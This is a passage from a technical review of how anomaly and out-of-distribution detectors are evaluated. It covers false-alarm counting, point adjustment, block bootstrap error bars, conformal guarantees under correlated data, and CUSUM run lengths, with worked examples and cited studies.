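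The supplement defines time to detect in frames, but its tables give no unit and it states no frame rate. The reported times seem unlikely to be in ordinary video frames. At ten frames a second, a three-minute event has 1,800 frames, so missing one such event would add 2.7 frames to the average over 679 events. An average of 3.0 would allow at most one miss and almost no delay on the other events. The figures may be in seconds or minutes, or the system may sample frames much less often. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't check the unit or recount the alerts under different rules.

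### How merging changes the count

The number of alarms also depends on when one alarm ends and the next begins. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, define an alarm as an unbroken run of flagged time steps that is as long as possible. Under this definition, a single unflagged time step splits one alarm into two.

A common alternative is to merge runs that have fewer than $g$ unflagged frames between them. A camera with at least one flag then has one more episode than it has gaps of at least $g$ frames. In the invented trace, raising $g$ from 10 to 11 frames, a change of one second, reverses the ranking because A drops from 24 episodes to one while B stays at 12.

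Some alarm software instead uses a cooldown, ignoring new flags for a fixed time after each alarm. With a five-minute cooldown, A raises three alarms during the twelve-minute reflection. A developer should use the same rule as the deployed system. If there isn't one yet, a sensible minimum gap is the time an operator needs to deal with an alarm, because extra flags during that time do little harm. Ideally, the developer chooses the gap before comparing detectors and also reports the counts for a few other gaps.

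Merging can also hide false alarms near real events. Suppose a detector flags a harmless frame two minutes before an event starts, then flags the event three minutes after it starts. If flags less than ten minutes apart are merged, these two become one alert that overlaps the event, and the false alarm is not counted. The merged alert also covers the start of the event, so the measured delay falls from three minutes to zero. To avoid this, the developer can measure delay from the original flags and merge false alarms only with each other.

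The supplement to STREAM-OOD does not state a minimum gap between alerts. A longer gap can only lower the number of false alerts. It usually lowers fragmentation too, but can raise it if a merged alert spans an event the detector had missed, because that event then contributes one instead of zero. Without knowing the gap, it is hard to compare the absolute figures with those of other systems. The comparison between methods is fairer if they all used the same rule, but another rule could still change the result, as it does for A and B.

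Wagner and colleagues go further and propose nine properties that a good metric should have. One applies to two detectors whose output differs only within a single normal stretch. The metric must give a better score to the detector with fewer false alarms there, however long those alarms last. The number of falsely flagged steps matters only if both detectors raise the same number of alarms. For example, a detector with one false alarm that fills a ten-hour stretch must score better than a detector with two that last a second each.

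This makes sense if each alarm sends out a technician and the alarm's length doesn't matter, but it makes less sense for a filter that blocks traffic for as long as an alarm lasts. Wagner and colleagues accept that some applications will need to relax or tighten the properties. None of the 37 existing metrics they checked had all nine.

### Why one hit should not count as a whole event

Event metrics usually count an event as detected after a single hit. Point adjustment, a popular scoring rule, goes further and counts every time step of the event as detected. Its effect is easiest to see in three standard measures, which are precision (the share of flagged steps that are anomalous), recall (the detection rate) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

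*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which point adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. Precision also rises, from 0.75 to 0.92, even though the detector's false alarms don't change. The adjustment adds true positives that the detector never flagged, so false positives make up a smaller share of the points counted as detections.

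Point adjustment can give random guessing a very high score, as Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains one event that lasts 1,000 steps, and a detector flags each step with a probability of 1% regardless of the data. It flags about 10 steps of the event and 90 normal steps, so its precision is 10%, its recall is 1% and its F1 is 0.02. But the probability that it misses the whole event is only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If it flags at least one step of the event, point adjustment counts all 1,000 as true positives. With 90 false positives, its precision is then 92%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.96. An operator would still get about 90 false alarms for one real event.

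Long events cause most of the inflation. The same detector would hit an event of 10 steps only 10% of the time. *Merlion* (2021), a paper on a software library for time series, notes this bias and offers a revised version that counts one true positive per detected event. In the example, one true positive against 90 false positives gives an F1 of 0.02. However, if the developer still counts false positives in steps, one false alarm of 90 steps outweighs many detected events in the revised version.

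*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a taxonomy of these metrics, recommends a composite F-score when any warning during the event is good enough. This score combines recall over events with precision over the unadjusted flags, and the random detector gets 0.18. Other researchers have kept point adjustment but made it stricter by requiring a hit within the first $k$ steps of the event or hits on at least $K$% of it. Both changes make random guessing less effective.

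In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested how often random guessing scores well under eleven replacements for point adjustment. The main test used 250 recordings with one event each. A metric failed on a recording if it gave a random detector at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. With a single random draw, no metric failed on more than 11% of recordings. Lyu also tested keeping the best of 41 attempts, much as a researcher might try many random seeds and report the best one. Affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an event, then failed on 98% of recordings. Ordinary AUC failed on 60%, and a version based on precision and recall failed on only 8%.

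Correlation helps to explain why AUC did so badly. Lyu's most successful random detector on this metric was a random walk, whose score changes slowly. All the steps of an event therefore get similar scores, and the AUC depends almost entirely on whether the walk happens to be high during the event, which it often is at least once in 41 attempts. If a random detector instead scored every step independently, its AUC on an event of 101 steps, the median length in these recordings, would nearly always be within 0.06 of 0.5, and 41 attempts would not bring it close to 0.9.

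Precision is harder to inflate in this way because only 0.34% of the steps in a typical recording are anomalous, so a random detector produces mostly false alarms. But on NAB, a benchmark where anomalies are more common, the best of 41 attempts still succeeded against one leading precision-based metric on 25% of recordings. Lyu's study is a single-author preprint, and stronger real detectors might have been harder to match. An operator can't tell from any of these scores how many alarms to expect, so a developer would still need to report false alarms per hour.

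### Error bars that respect correlation

A false-alarm rate needs an error bar that allows for correlation. Developers often use the bootstrap, which recomputes the rate on many artificial test sets that they draw at random, with replacement, from the real one. If they draw single frames, they break up the runs of false alarms and the interval comes out too narrow. They should draw whole clips, users or blocks of time instead:

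1. Run the detector once on the original data, in the original order, and record its alarms.
2. Divide the data into units that are roughly independent of each other, such as cameras or users. For each unit, record the number of alarm episodes and the hours of harmless data.
3. Draw as many units as the test set contains, with replacement. Divide their total number of episodes by their total hours.
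4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The first step matters for stateful detectors because, if the developer feeds them resampled footage, they will react to the artificial jumps between pieces. To compare two detectors, the developer should compute both detectors' rates on each draw and find the interval for the difference, so that each draw tests both on the same easy and difficult cameras.

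In the invented trace, A flags 0.56% of frames. Resampling frames gives a 95% interval of 0.51% to 0.61%, while resampling cameras gives 0% to 1.7%. Even the wider interval is unreliable, because four cameras are too few and no resample can include a camera worse than camera 1. B has three alarms on every camera, so every resample gives the same number of alarms per hour and the interval has zero width. With so few cameras, it is safer to calculate an exact interval for the share of cameras that have a false alarm. For A, which has false alarms on one camera out of four, this interval is 0.6% to 81%. The bootstrap also fails when a test has no false alarms, since every resample then gives a rate of zero, but the rule of three still works if it is applied to whole clips or cameras.

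There is also a formula that gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap when there are many units. If unit $i$ has $a_i$ alarm episodes in $h_i$ hours, and there are $m$ units, the rate is $r=\sum a_i/\sum h_i$ and its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(r)\approx\frac{1}{\sum_i h_i}\sqrt{\frac{m}{m-1}\sum_i (a_i-r h_i)^2}.$$

Each term in the sum compares a unit's actual number of episodes with the number expected at the average rate. If a few cameras cause most of the false alarms, these differences are large and so is the standard error.

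If the test set is one long recording from a single camera, the developer can cut it into blocks of time and resample the blocks. Each block should be much longer than both a typical alarm episode and the time over which scores stay correlated, but there should still be at least a few dozen blocks. To check the block length, the developer can keep doubling it until the confidence interval stops getting wider. If false alarms follow a daily cycle, each block should cover whole days. A week of footage then provides at most seven blocks, too few for a reliable interval.

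The right unit to resample also depends on what the developer wants to claim. For a claim about new cameras, the developer should resample cameras. For a claim about next month on the same cameras, it is better to resample days and keep each day's data from all cameras together, because low sun could cause false alarms across a city on the same afternoon. A claim about new cameras next month requires resampling both cameras and days.

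Khalili and colleagues give no error bars in the supplement, but a rough calculation shows how large they could be. If false alarms occurred independently at a constant rate, a rate of 1.6 per hour measured over 739 normal hours would have a standard error of 0.05. If the true rate instead varies between intersections with a standard deviation of 1 per hour, the standard error for an average over 30 intersections is at least 0.18.

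With that much variation, the comparison between seen and unseen intersections would be very imprecise, because the difference between an average over 20 intersections and one over ten others would have a standard error of about 0.39 false alarms per hour. The measured increase of 0.1 would be compatible with a true increase of almost 0.9 or a decrease of almost 0.7. The comparison between the learned hazard and CUSUM is probably more precise, because both presumably processed the same video and much of the variation between intersections would cancel out. Khalili and colleagues could check this by resampling whole intersections and recomputing the difference each time.

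## Do conformal guarantees on false alarms hold when inputs are correlated?

Conformal methods set a detector's threshold so that, on average, it flags at most a chosen share of harmless inputs, whatever their distribution. The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, so correlation can break it. The size of the error depends mostly on how many independent scenes, users or stretches of time the calibration set contains. For a target false-positive rate of 1% per frame, the actual rate can be 9% with 1,000 calibration frames from ten scenes, but it stays at about 1% with 100,000 frames from 1,000 scenes.

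### Why the guarantee holds for exchangeable inputs

Suppose a developer has $n$ harmless calibration scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$, and a new input scores $S_{n+1}$. The conformal p-value of the new input is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n: S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, so $p$ is the share of all $n+1$ scores that are at least as high as the new one. The detector flags the input if $p\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the nominal false-positive rate.

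The proof is short. Let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, and call a score extreme if at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, including itself, are at least as high. The detector flags the new input exactly when its score is extreme. At most $k$ scores can be extreme, because all extreme scores are at least as high as the lowest extreme score. If the scores are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be extreme, so the new input's score is extreme with probability at most $k/(n+1)\le\alpha$. If there are also no ties, exactly $k$ scores are extreme, so the false-positive rate is exactly $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number.

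The proof holds whether the scores are good or bad, but the developer must fix the scoring function before calibration. PyOD's version of ECOD fails this condition because its scores depend on the rest of the batch, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several other PyOD detectors also fail it.

### A thousand frames from ten scenes

Suppose the calibration set has 100 frames from each of ten scenes. All frames from a scene get the same score, and the scores of different scenes are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The developer chooses $\alpha=1\%$.

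The detector flags a new frame if at most nine calibration scores are as high as its own. Calibration scores come in blocks of 100 equal values, so this happens only when none are as high. A frame from a new scene therefore triggers an alarm only if its scene scores higher than all ten calibration scenes. Each of the eleven scenes is equally likely to score highest, so the true false-positive rate is 1/11, or 9.1%. Any nominal level from 0.1% to 10% gives the same result, because with ten calibration scenes the rate can only change in steps of 1/11.

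If the test frames come from the same ten scenes, the measured false alarm rate is 0%. Each test frame ties with the 100 calibration frames from its own scene, so its p-value is at least 101/1,001, or 10.1%. This is consistent with the theorem, because a random split makes the calibration and test frames exchangeable and 0% is below 1%. But the result applies only to those ten scenes. In a deployment where a fifth of the frames come from new scenes and the rest from the original ten, the overall rate would be 1.8%.

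The rates change as follows with more scenes, still at a nominal level of 1%:

| Calibration set | Average rate on new scenes | Range for 95% of calibration sets | Rate on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames from 10 scenes | 9.1% | 0.3% to 31% | 0% |
| 10,000 frames from 100 scenes | 1.0% | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0% |
| 100,000 frames from 1,000 scenes | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 frames from 1,000 scenes | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.9% |

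The last two rows have the same rates, so the 99 extra frames per scene add nothing. In this example, the average rate is correct once there are about $1/\alpha$ scenes.

### One threshold can be far from the average

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer could have drawn, but an operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year gets the false alarm rate of one set. Even with 1,000 independent frames, that rate can easily be 0.5% or 1.5% instead of the nominal 1%. With ten scenes, the rate depends on the score of the highest-scoring scene, and only about one calibration set in ten gives a rate of 1% or less.

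There are guarantees for a single calibration set, but they need independent data too. Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams*, give one for $m$ independent calibration scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of these scores, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For $m=1{,}000$, $\alpha=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, this limit is 4.9%. But 5% of the calibration sets drawn from ten scenes give a false-alarm rate above 26%. Setting $m=10$, the number of scenes, makes the limit valid again but raises it to 40%, which is too high to be useful.

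The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe offers a correction for the same purpose. It raises the p-values so that they are valid for at least, say, 90% of calibration sets, which makes the detector miss more anomalies. If the developer enters 1,000 frames from ten scenes, the software will treat their scores as independent, and the correction will be much too small.

### Bounds for weakly dependent streams

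Conformal thresholds often work well on time series in practice. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain this for stationary streams whose dependence fades with time. They measure the dependence by a mixing coefficient $\beta(g)$. This compares the actual joint distribution of two stretches of the stream, separated by $g$ inputs, with the distribution they would have if they were independent. The coefficient is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two distributions give to any event. If the detector scores each input alone and its developer trained it on separate data, then

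$$P(\text{false alarm on the next input})\le\alpha+\min_g\left\{\frac{g}{n+1}+2\beta(g)\right\}.$$

The proof works by deleting $g$ calibration scores so that a gap separates the new input from the others. Deleting $g$ scores out of $n$ can change the new score's rank by at most $g$ places, which accounts for the first term. After the deletion, the new input is nearly independent of the remaining scores, so swapping its place with theirs changes the probability of an alarm by at most $2\beta(g)$.

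Barber and Pananjady illustrate this with simulated data in which each error is the sum of the latest $t+1$ random shocks. Errors more than $t$ steps apart share no shocks and are independent, so $\beta(t)=0$ and the extra false-positive rate is at most $t/(n+1)$. In a million trials per setting, with a nominal false-positive rate of 10%, the excess appeared to be proportional to $t$ and inversely proportional to $n$.

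For $t=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the bound allows the false alarm rate to exceed its nominal value by one percentage point. That hardly matters at a nominal rate of 10%, but it could double a nominal rate of 1%. Anomaly detectors usually need low rates, so by this bound they need much longer calibration streams than a forecaster with 90% prediction intervals.

For a camera, suppose that each frame has a 1% chance of starting a new scene, so that scenes last 100 frames on average, with one score per scene as before. Two stretches are then dependent only if no new scene starts between them, which gives $\beta(g)=0.99^{g+1}$. The most that the bound allows on top of $\alpha$ is:

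- 40 percentage points with 1,000 calibration frames
- 0.9 percentage points with 100,000 frames
- 0.1 percentage points with 1,000,000 frames

No general bound of this kind could be much smaller, because Barber and Pananjady construct stationary streams whose excess false-positive rate is about a quarter of what the bound allows. But the excess can be much smaller for particular streams. If there are no ties, the same analysis also limits how far the false-positive rate can fall below $\alpha$.

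The guarantee weakens further if the detector's score uses the previous $L$ inputs. Neighbouring scores then share inputs, so the scores are not exchangeable even when the inputs are. The first term of the bound becomes $(g+L)/(n-L+1)$. With $L=20$ and 1,000 calibration inputs, a nominal false alarm rate of 1% could become 3% even on independent inputs. The guarantee also weakens if the developer trains the score on the data just before the calibration set, because the earliest calibration inputs then resemble the training data and may get unusually low scores.

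Barber and Pananjady's theorem covers only the input right after the calibration data. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) covers any later input in a test set, as well as the share of inputs flagged over the whole set. The bound on this share holds with high probability for a single calibration set and a single test set, which is closer to what an operator needs. The paper also shows that if dependence fades fast enough, the error shrinks with $n$ at the same rate as for independent data.

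The bound is looser as a result. For the camera above with a million calibration frames, the theorem bounds the error from calibration alone at roughly six percentage points, with 95% confidence. The variance formula for a measured false-positive rate suggests that the actual error would usually be below 0.3 points. The theorem shows that a long enough calibration stream works, but a developer who used it to choose the length would collect far more data than necessary.

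These bounds help only if $\beta(g)$ becomes small for some gap $g$ much shorter than the calibration stream. Dependence on a particular camera or user never fades, so a longer stream doesn't meet this condition.

### Recalibrating as the stream continues

A detector can also update its calibration set as it runs. Ishimtsev and colleagues score each stretch of a data stream by its average distance to the most similar recent stretches, and compute the stretch's p-value from the latest $m$ scores. They expect these p-values to be valid at least for independent data, but their stretches overlap, so neighbouring inputs are correlated even when the measurements are independent.

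A queue can still help a lot when frames within a scene are correlated. Suppose each scene has exactly 100 frames, all with the same score, and the detector ranks each frame in a queue of the latest 1,000, including the frame itself. At $\alpha=1\%$, it flags a frame if at most ten scores in the queue are as high as its own. When a scene scores higher than the ten before it, the detector flags only its first ten frames, because by the eleventh the queue holds eleven scores that high. This happens in one scene in eleven, and the detector flags a tenth of that scene's frames, so the false alarm rate is 0.9%. A threshold fixed on ten earlier scenes would flag all 100 frames of a scene that scored higher than those ten.

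The same mechanism makes this detector miss the later inputs in a long attack. If an attacker sends 100 similar inputs with very high scores, the detector flags the first ten and lets the other 90 through. That may be acceptable if a person investigates after the first alarm, but not if the detector is meant to block each harmful input. The operator could prevent this by keeping flagged inputs out of the queue, but then a harmless new scene would cause alarms for as long as it lasted.

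Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give past scores different weights instead of treating them all equally. A forecasting model, trained beforehand on many other time series, predicts the next values of the signal. The score is the size of the prediction error, and its p-value is

$$p_w=\frac{1+\sum_{i:\,S_i\ge S_{n+1}}w_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

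with every weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. After every ten inputs, the method adjusts the weights slightly to make recent p-values more evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for harmless data. The weights must add up to at least 99 in the experiments, because otherwise no p-value could be as low as 1%.

The method forecasts each value 15 times, from one to 15 steps ahead, and uses the median of the 15 p-values. Taking the median can by itself raise the false-positive rate. If each p-value is valid, then on average at most $15\alpha$ of the 15 are at or below $\alpha$. The median is at or below $\alpha$ only if at least eight of them are, which happens with probability at most $15\alpha/8$.

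For each single forecast, Martinez Gil and colleagues rely on a 2023 theorem by Rina Foygel Barber and others, which limits the false-positive rate to

$$\alpha+\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if the new score is swapped with score $i$. The bound suits gradual shifts, where recent scores have small $d_i$ and can get large weights. As Barber and Pananjady point out, the bound can be very weak for strongly dependent series. In the ten-scene example, a swap would leave one odd score inside a block of 99 equal ones, so the swapped sequence could always be distinguished from the original. Every $d_i$ is therefore 1, and the bound allows a false-positive rate of 100%. The theorem also treats the weights as fixed in advance, but this method learns them from the same stream.

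Learned weights can't make up for scenes that are missing from the calibration data. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the same limitation in a related method, which weights calibration inputs by how common similar inputs are in deployment.

### Measured rates against nominal ones

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested their method on seven public datasets with three forecasting models. They compared it with an ordinary conformal threshold, calibrated once on the harmless start of each series, and with a threshold based on a normal distribution. Each range below spans the three models' results. Calibration error is the gap between the nominal and measured false-positive rates.

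| Method | False-positive rate per time step | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 7.7% to 8.4% | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Fixed conformal threshold | 10.7% to 12.0% | 3.8 to 4.4 |
| Normal distribution | 11.9% to 12.8% | 7.5 to 9.0 |

Adaptive weighting reduces the error of the fixed conformal threshold by about a third. However, the team used the labels to choose each method's threshold afterwards for the best detection score. The errors were therefore measured at different nominal false-alarm rates, which no operator could have chosen in advance. An error of 2.5 points would be minor at a nominal rate of 20%, but at 1% it could mean more than three times as many false alarms as expected.

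The team also plotted the measured rate against the nominal one for low nominal rates. The adaptive method's measured rate usually stayed closest to the nominal rate or below it, and varied least between datasets. This may be partly due to how the queue described above behaves. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method flags the start of an anomalous stretch and then adapts to it, and they consider the smaller number of alarms an advantage.

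None of these comparisons isolates correlation, because real series also drift. The team's simulations don't isolate it either, because they draw independent values around a mean that wanders or jumps. In the version with jumps, the mean changes by one standard deviation every 500 steps. A conformal threshold set from the first 100 values fails there because the distribution has shifted. Barber and Pananjady's simulation separates correlation from drift, but its simple moving sums are very different from camera footage or user prompts.

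### Windows as the unit

Another approach is to give each window of consecutive inputs one p-value, so that correlation inside the window no longer matters. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) presents one such detector, CODiT, and tests it on driving footage and recordings of people walking. CODiT uses a model that has learned how its output should change when the timing of a normal window changes, for instance when the window is reversed. A window gets a high score if the output doesn't change as expected.

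CODiT computes several p-values for each window and combines them by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

$$F=-2\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j.$$

If the $K$ p-values are independent and uniform, $F$ has a known distribution (chi-squared with $2K$ degrees of freedom), which gives the threshold. Dependence can make the false alarm rate much higher than intended. In the extreme case of five identical p-values, a nominal rate of 1% becomes 9.8%. The paper describes CODiT's predictions as independent, but they are all based on the same window. An odd but harmless window could lower several p-values at once, even if each came from its own calibration set.

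The windows must also be exchangeable. If the developer cuts the thousand calibration frames of the ten-scene example into 50 windows of 20 frames, each scene supplies five identical windows. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per window, the true rate on new scenes is still 1/11, or about 9%. Windows solve the problem only if they are longer than the stretch over which frames depend on each other, and then a recording yields few of them.

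For recordings of varying length, CODiT merges the p-values of overlapping windows, which are dependent. Some merging rules remain valid under any dependence. The Bonferroni method flags a recording of $K$ windows if any p-value is at most $\alpha/K$. The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for each window, which is at most $\alpha$. But with 100 windows and $\alpha=1\%$, one window needs a p-value of at most 0.01%, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration windows. Twice the arithmetic mean of the p-values is also valid under any dependence, but a short anomaly barely affects it. Martingales, which the next section discusses, combine p-values over a stream with no fixed end.

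### Calibrating on whole groups

A developer who knows which inputs belong together can restore the guarantee by treating each group as one unit. The simplest way is to pick one random frame from each calibration scene. If the scenes are exchangeable, these frames and a random frame from a new scene are exchangeable too, so the ordinary p-value is valid.

To avoid discarding the other frames, the developer can give every scene equal weight. Let $G$ be the number of calibration scenes and $f_j(s)$ the share of frames in scene $j$ that score at least $s$. A new frame with score $s$ then gets the p-value

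$$p=\frac{1+\sum_{j=1}^{G}f_j(s)}{G+1}.$$

To see why this is valid, suppose the developer also had all the frames of the new scene. They could then replace the 1 in the numerator with the share of those frames that score at least $s$, which would give the new frame's exact rank among all $G+1$ scenes, with each scene weighted equally. Under exchangeability, the new frame is a random draw from this weighted collection, so its rank is at or below $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The actual formula uses 1 because the other frames are unknown. Since the share is never more than 1, this can only raise the p-value, which may prevent alarms but can't add any.

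With ten scenes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, so a detector set to a nominal false alarm rate of 1% never raises an alarm. It causes no false alarms, but it can't detect any anomalies either until the developer has at least 99 scenes. Even with 99 scenes, one calibration set in twenty would give a false alarm rate above 3% in the example with constant scores, because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring scene.

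The p-value above controls the false alarm rate for a random frame from a random new scene. Long scenes contribute more frames to real traffic, so if their frames are also flagged more often, the share of all frames flagged will exceed $\alpha$. If the operator cares about how many scenes contain a false alarm, the developer can score each calibration scene by its highest-scoring frame and compare new frames with those maxima. On average over calibration sets, at most a share $\alpha$ of new harmless scenes will then contain any false alarm. This only works if new scenes are about as long as the calibration scenes.

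The right group is the largest unit that will be new in deployment. For a prompt filter, this can be the customer rather than the user. If a new customer's 500 employees all use the same template, they will all trigger the filter or none will. The developer then needs at least 99 customers in the calibration set for a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, however many users each customer has.

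## Why do detectors that accumulate evidence raise more false alarms on correlated inputs?

Some detectors add up scores over many inputs to detect changes too small to see in a single input. This works because independent fluctuations largely cancel out in a sum. If harmless inputs are positively correlated, their fluctuations push the sum in the same direction for a while, and it can cross the alarm threshold without any real change. An alarm that should fire on 0.13% of harmless windows can then fire on 16% of them. Developers can correct for this, but the corrected detectors usually take longer to detect real changes.

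### Averages over a window

The simplest of these detectors averages the last $w$ scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. If harmless scores are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{w}$. A common threshold is $\mu + 3\sigma/\sqrt{w}$, which such an average exceeds 0.13% of the time if it is normally distributed.

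Now suppose each score keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous score's deviation from the mean, plus an independent shock $\varepsilon_t$:

$$X_t-\mu=\varphi(X_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t.$$

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Scores $h$ steps apart have correlation $\varphi^h$. The earlier variance formula for a measured false-positive rate also applies to an average of scores, so for a long window

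$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{w}\left(1+2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\varphi^h\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{w}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

If the developer keeps the threshold for independent scores, the share of harmless windows that exceed it depends strongly on $\varphi$:

| $\varphi$ | Variance factor | False-positive rate per window |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.00001% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.13% |
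| 0.5 | 3 | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 24.6% |

Negative correlation lowers the rate, because a low score then tends to follow a high one and the two cancel.

The table applies to long windows. With $\varphi=0.8$ and normally distributed scores, the false-alarm rate is 0.13% for a window of one score, 1.3% for two scores and 13% for 20. Lengthening the window therefore produces more false alarms here, although developers often do it to make a detector more reliable. A developer who knows that $\varphi=0.8$ can restore the 0.13% rate by placing the threshold three times as far above the mean, but the window must then be nine times as long to detect a change of the same size.

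Structural dependence is worse, because it doesn't fade within the window. If all the prompts in a window come from one user, and any two of their scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance factor is $1+(w-1)\rho$, as for the clips discussed earlier. With $\rho=0.1$, the three-sigma alarm fires on 18% of windows of 100 prompts and 38% of windows of 1,000. As windows get longer, the rate approaches 50%, because the detector flags almost every harmless user whose average score is above $\mu$.

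### Tests that compare two samples

Another common design compares recent inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm if the two seem to come from different distributions. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a popular version based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the recent window, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

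A permutation test is then used to check whether this value is unusually large. The test pools all the inputs, repeatedly relabels them at random as "reference" or "recent", and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of random labellings that give a value at least as large as the real one. It is valid if every labelling is equally likely, which is true for exchangeable inputs.

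Suppose the reference sample has 100 frames from each of ten scenes, and the recent window has 100 frames from an eleventh. Let the similarity be 1 for two frames of the same scene and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then $0.1+1-0=1.1$. A random labelling spreads all eleven scenes over both samples, which gives a value of about 0.01. The test therefore raises an alarm for almost every new scene. It would also raise an alarm if the camera returned to one of the ten reference scenes, because the squared MMD would still be 0.9.

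The developer could relabel whole scenes instead of frames, but with eleven scenes the p-value could then never be below 1/11. Conformal calibration on whole scenes has the same limit.

Cobb and Van Looveren consider this kind of problem normal in practice. Their main example is a camera whose recent images were all taken at night, while its reference sample covers day and night. Search engines receive bursts of similar queries after a news story, and food delivery orders depend on the weather. Developers often respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at finding the changes that matter.

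### CUSUM and average run length

CUSUM, the classical method that accumulates evidence of a change, doesn't need a window of fixed length. It starts at $S_0=0$ and updates a running sum with each score $x_t$:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the sum $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The developer chooses $k$ slightly above the average harmless score, so the sum usually stays near zero. If a change raises the average above $k$, the sum climbs.

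The usual measure of such a detector is its average run length (ARL), the average number of inputs until the first alarm. ARL₀ is the average when no change happens, which is the mean time to false alarm from earlier, measured in inputs. ARL₁ is the average delay between a change and the alarm. Even when ARL₀ is high, the first false alarm can come much sooner than the average.

A small example shows what correlation does to ARL₀. Suppose 20% of harmless frames look odd. CUSUM adds 1 for an odd frame, subtracts 1 for an ordinary one, never goes below zero, and raises an alarm at 5. If the frames are independent, the sum takes five frames on average to get from 0 to 1. Each later step takes five frames plus four times the average for the previous step, because the sum falls back from its current level four times on average before it moves up, and must repeat the previous step after each fall.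 The five steps take 5, 25, 105, 425 and 1,705 frames on average, so ARL₀ is 2,265.

Now suppose the frames come in scenes of four, and 20% of scenes consist entirely of odd frames. One odd scene raises the sum to 4, and an ordinary scene brings it back to 0. The detector raises an alarm at the first frame of the second odd scene in a row. Two odd scenes in a row take 30 scenes to occur on average, so ARL₀ is $29\times4+1=117$ frames, about a nineteenth of the value for independent frames.

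Correlation has the opposite effect on a stateless detector that flags every unusual frame. Its ARL₀ rises from 5 frames to 17 because its false alarms come in clusters with longer gaps between them. A developer who compares the two detectors on shuffled frames would greatly overestimate CUSUM's advantage.

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in control charts, which factories use to monitor production. Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, tests Bagshaw and Johnson's approximations for the run length of CUSUM and derives a new one for autoregressive data after a change. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* gives an approximate formula for ARL₀ on AR(1) data. The formula covers a variant of CUSUM whose sum, like the one in the example, moves up and down between zero and the alarm level in steps that tend to repeat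 their direction. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculates run lengths for AR(1) data with added random error. Correlation significantly affected both CUSUM and EWMA, which averages past values but gives recent ones more weight.

STREAM-OOD is less informative about the effect of correlation. CUSUM had the highest false-alarm rate of the methods it compared, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of correlation from that of other differences between the methods.

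### Run lengths in recent change-point research

Some recent work still assumes independence when deriving run lengths. *Beyond Euclidean Summaries* (Zeng, Huang and Chen, 2026) presents a detector for streams that arrive in batches, such as each day's online comments. The detector calculates two statistics for each batch and raises an alarm when either exceeds its threshold. If the statistics are i.i.d. and a harmless batch triggers an alarm with probability $p$, a false alarm occurs every $1/p$ batches on average. With a nominal rate of 5% for each statistic, the formula guarantees an average of about ten batches between false alarms, or slightly fewer after allowing for the limited calibration data.

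Zeng and colleagues set all detectors to the same ARL₀ and then compare their ARL₁. This is sensible, but detectors with equal ARL₀ on independent batches can have very different ARL₀ on correlated ones. The paper's synthetic streams don't test for this difference because each step gets a new random distortion.

They also tested the detectors on Reddit comments about vaccines, using 50 days for calibration and 50 for monitoring. One of the baselines, Hotelling's T², measures how far a batch's average lies from its usual range. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% a day, it raised alarms on 13 of the 50 monitoring days, mostly days without a matching event on the team's list of vaccine news. If all 100 days were exchangeable, the probability of 13 or more alarms would be about 0.2%.

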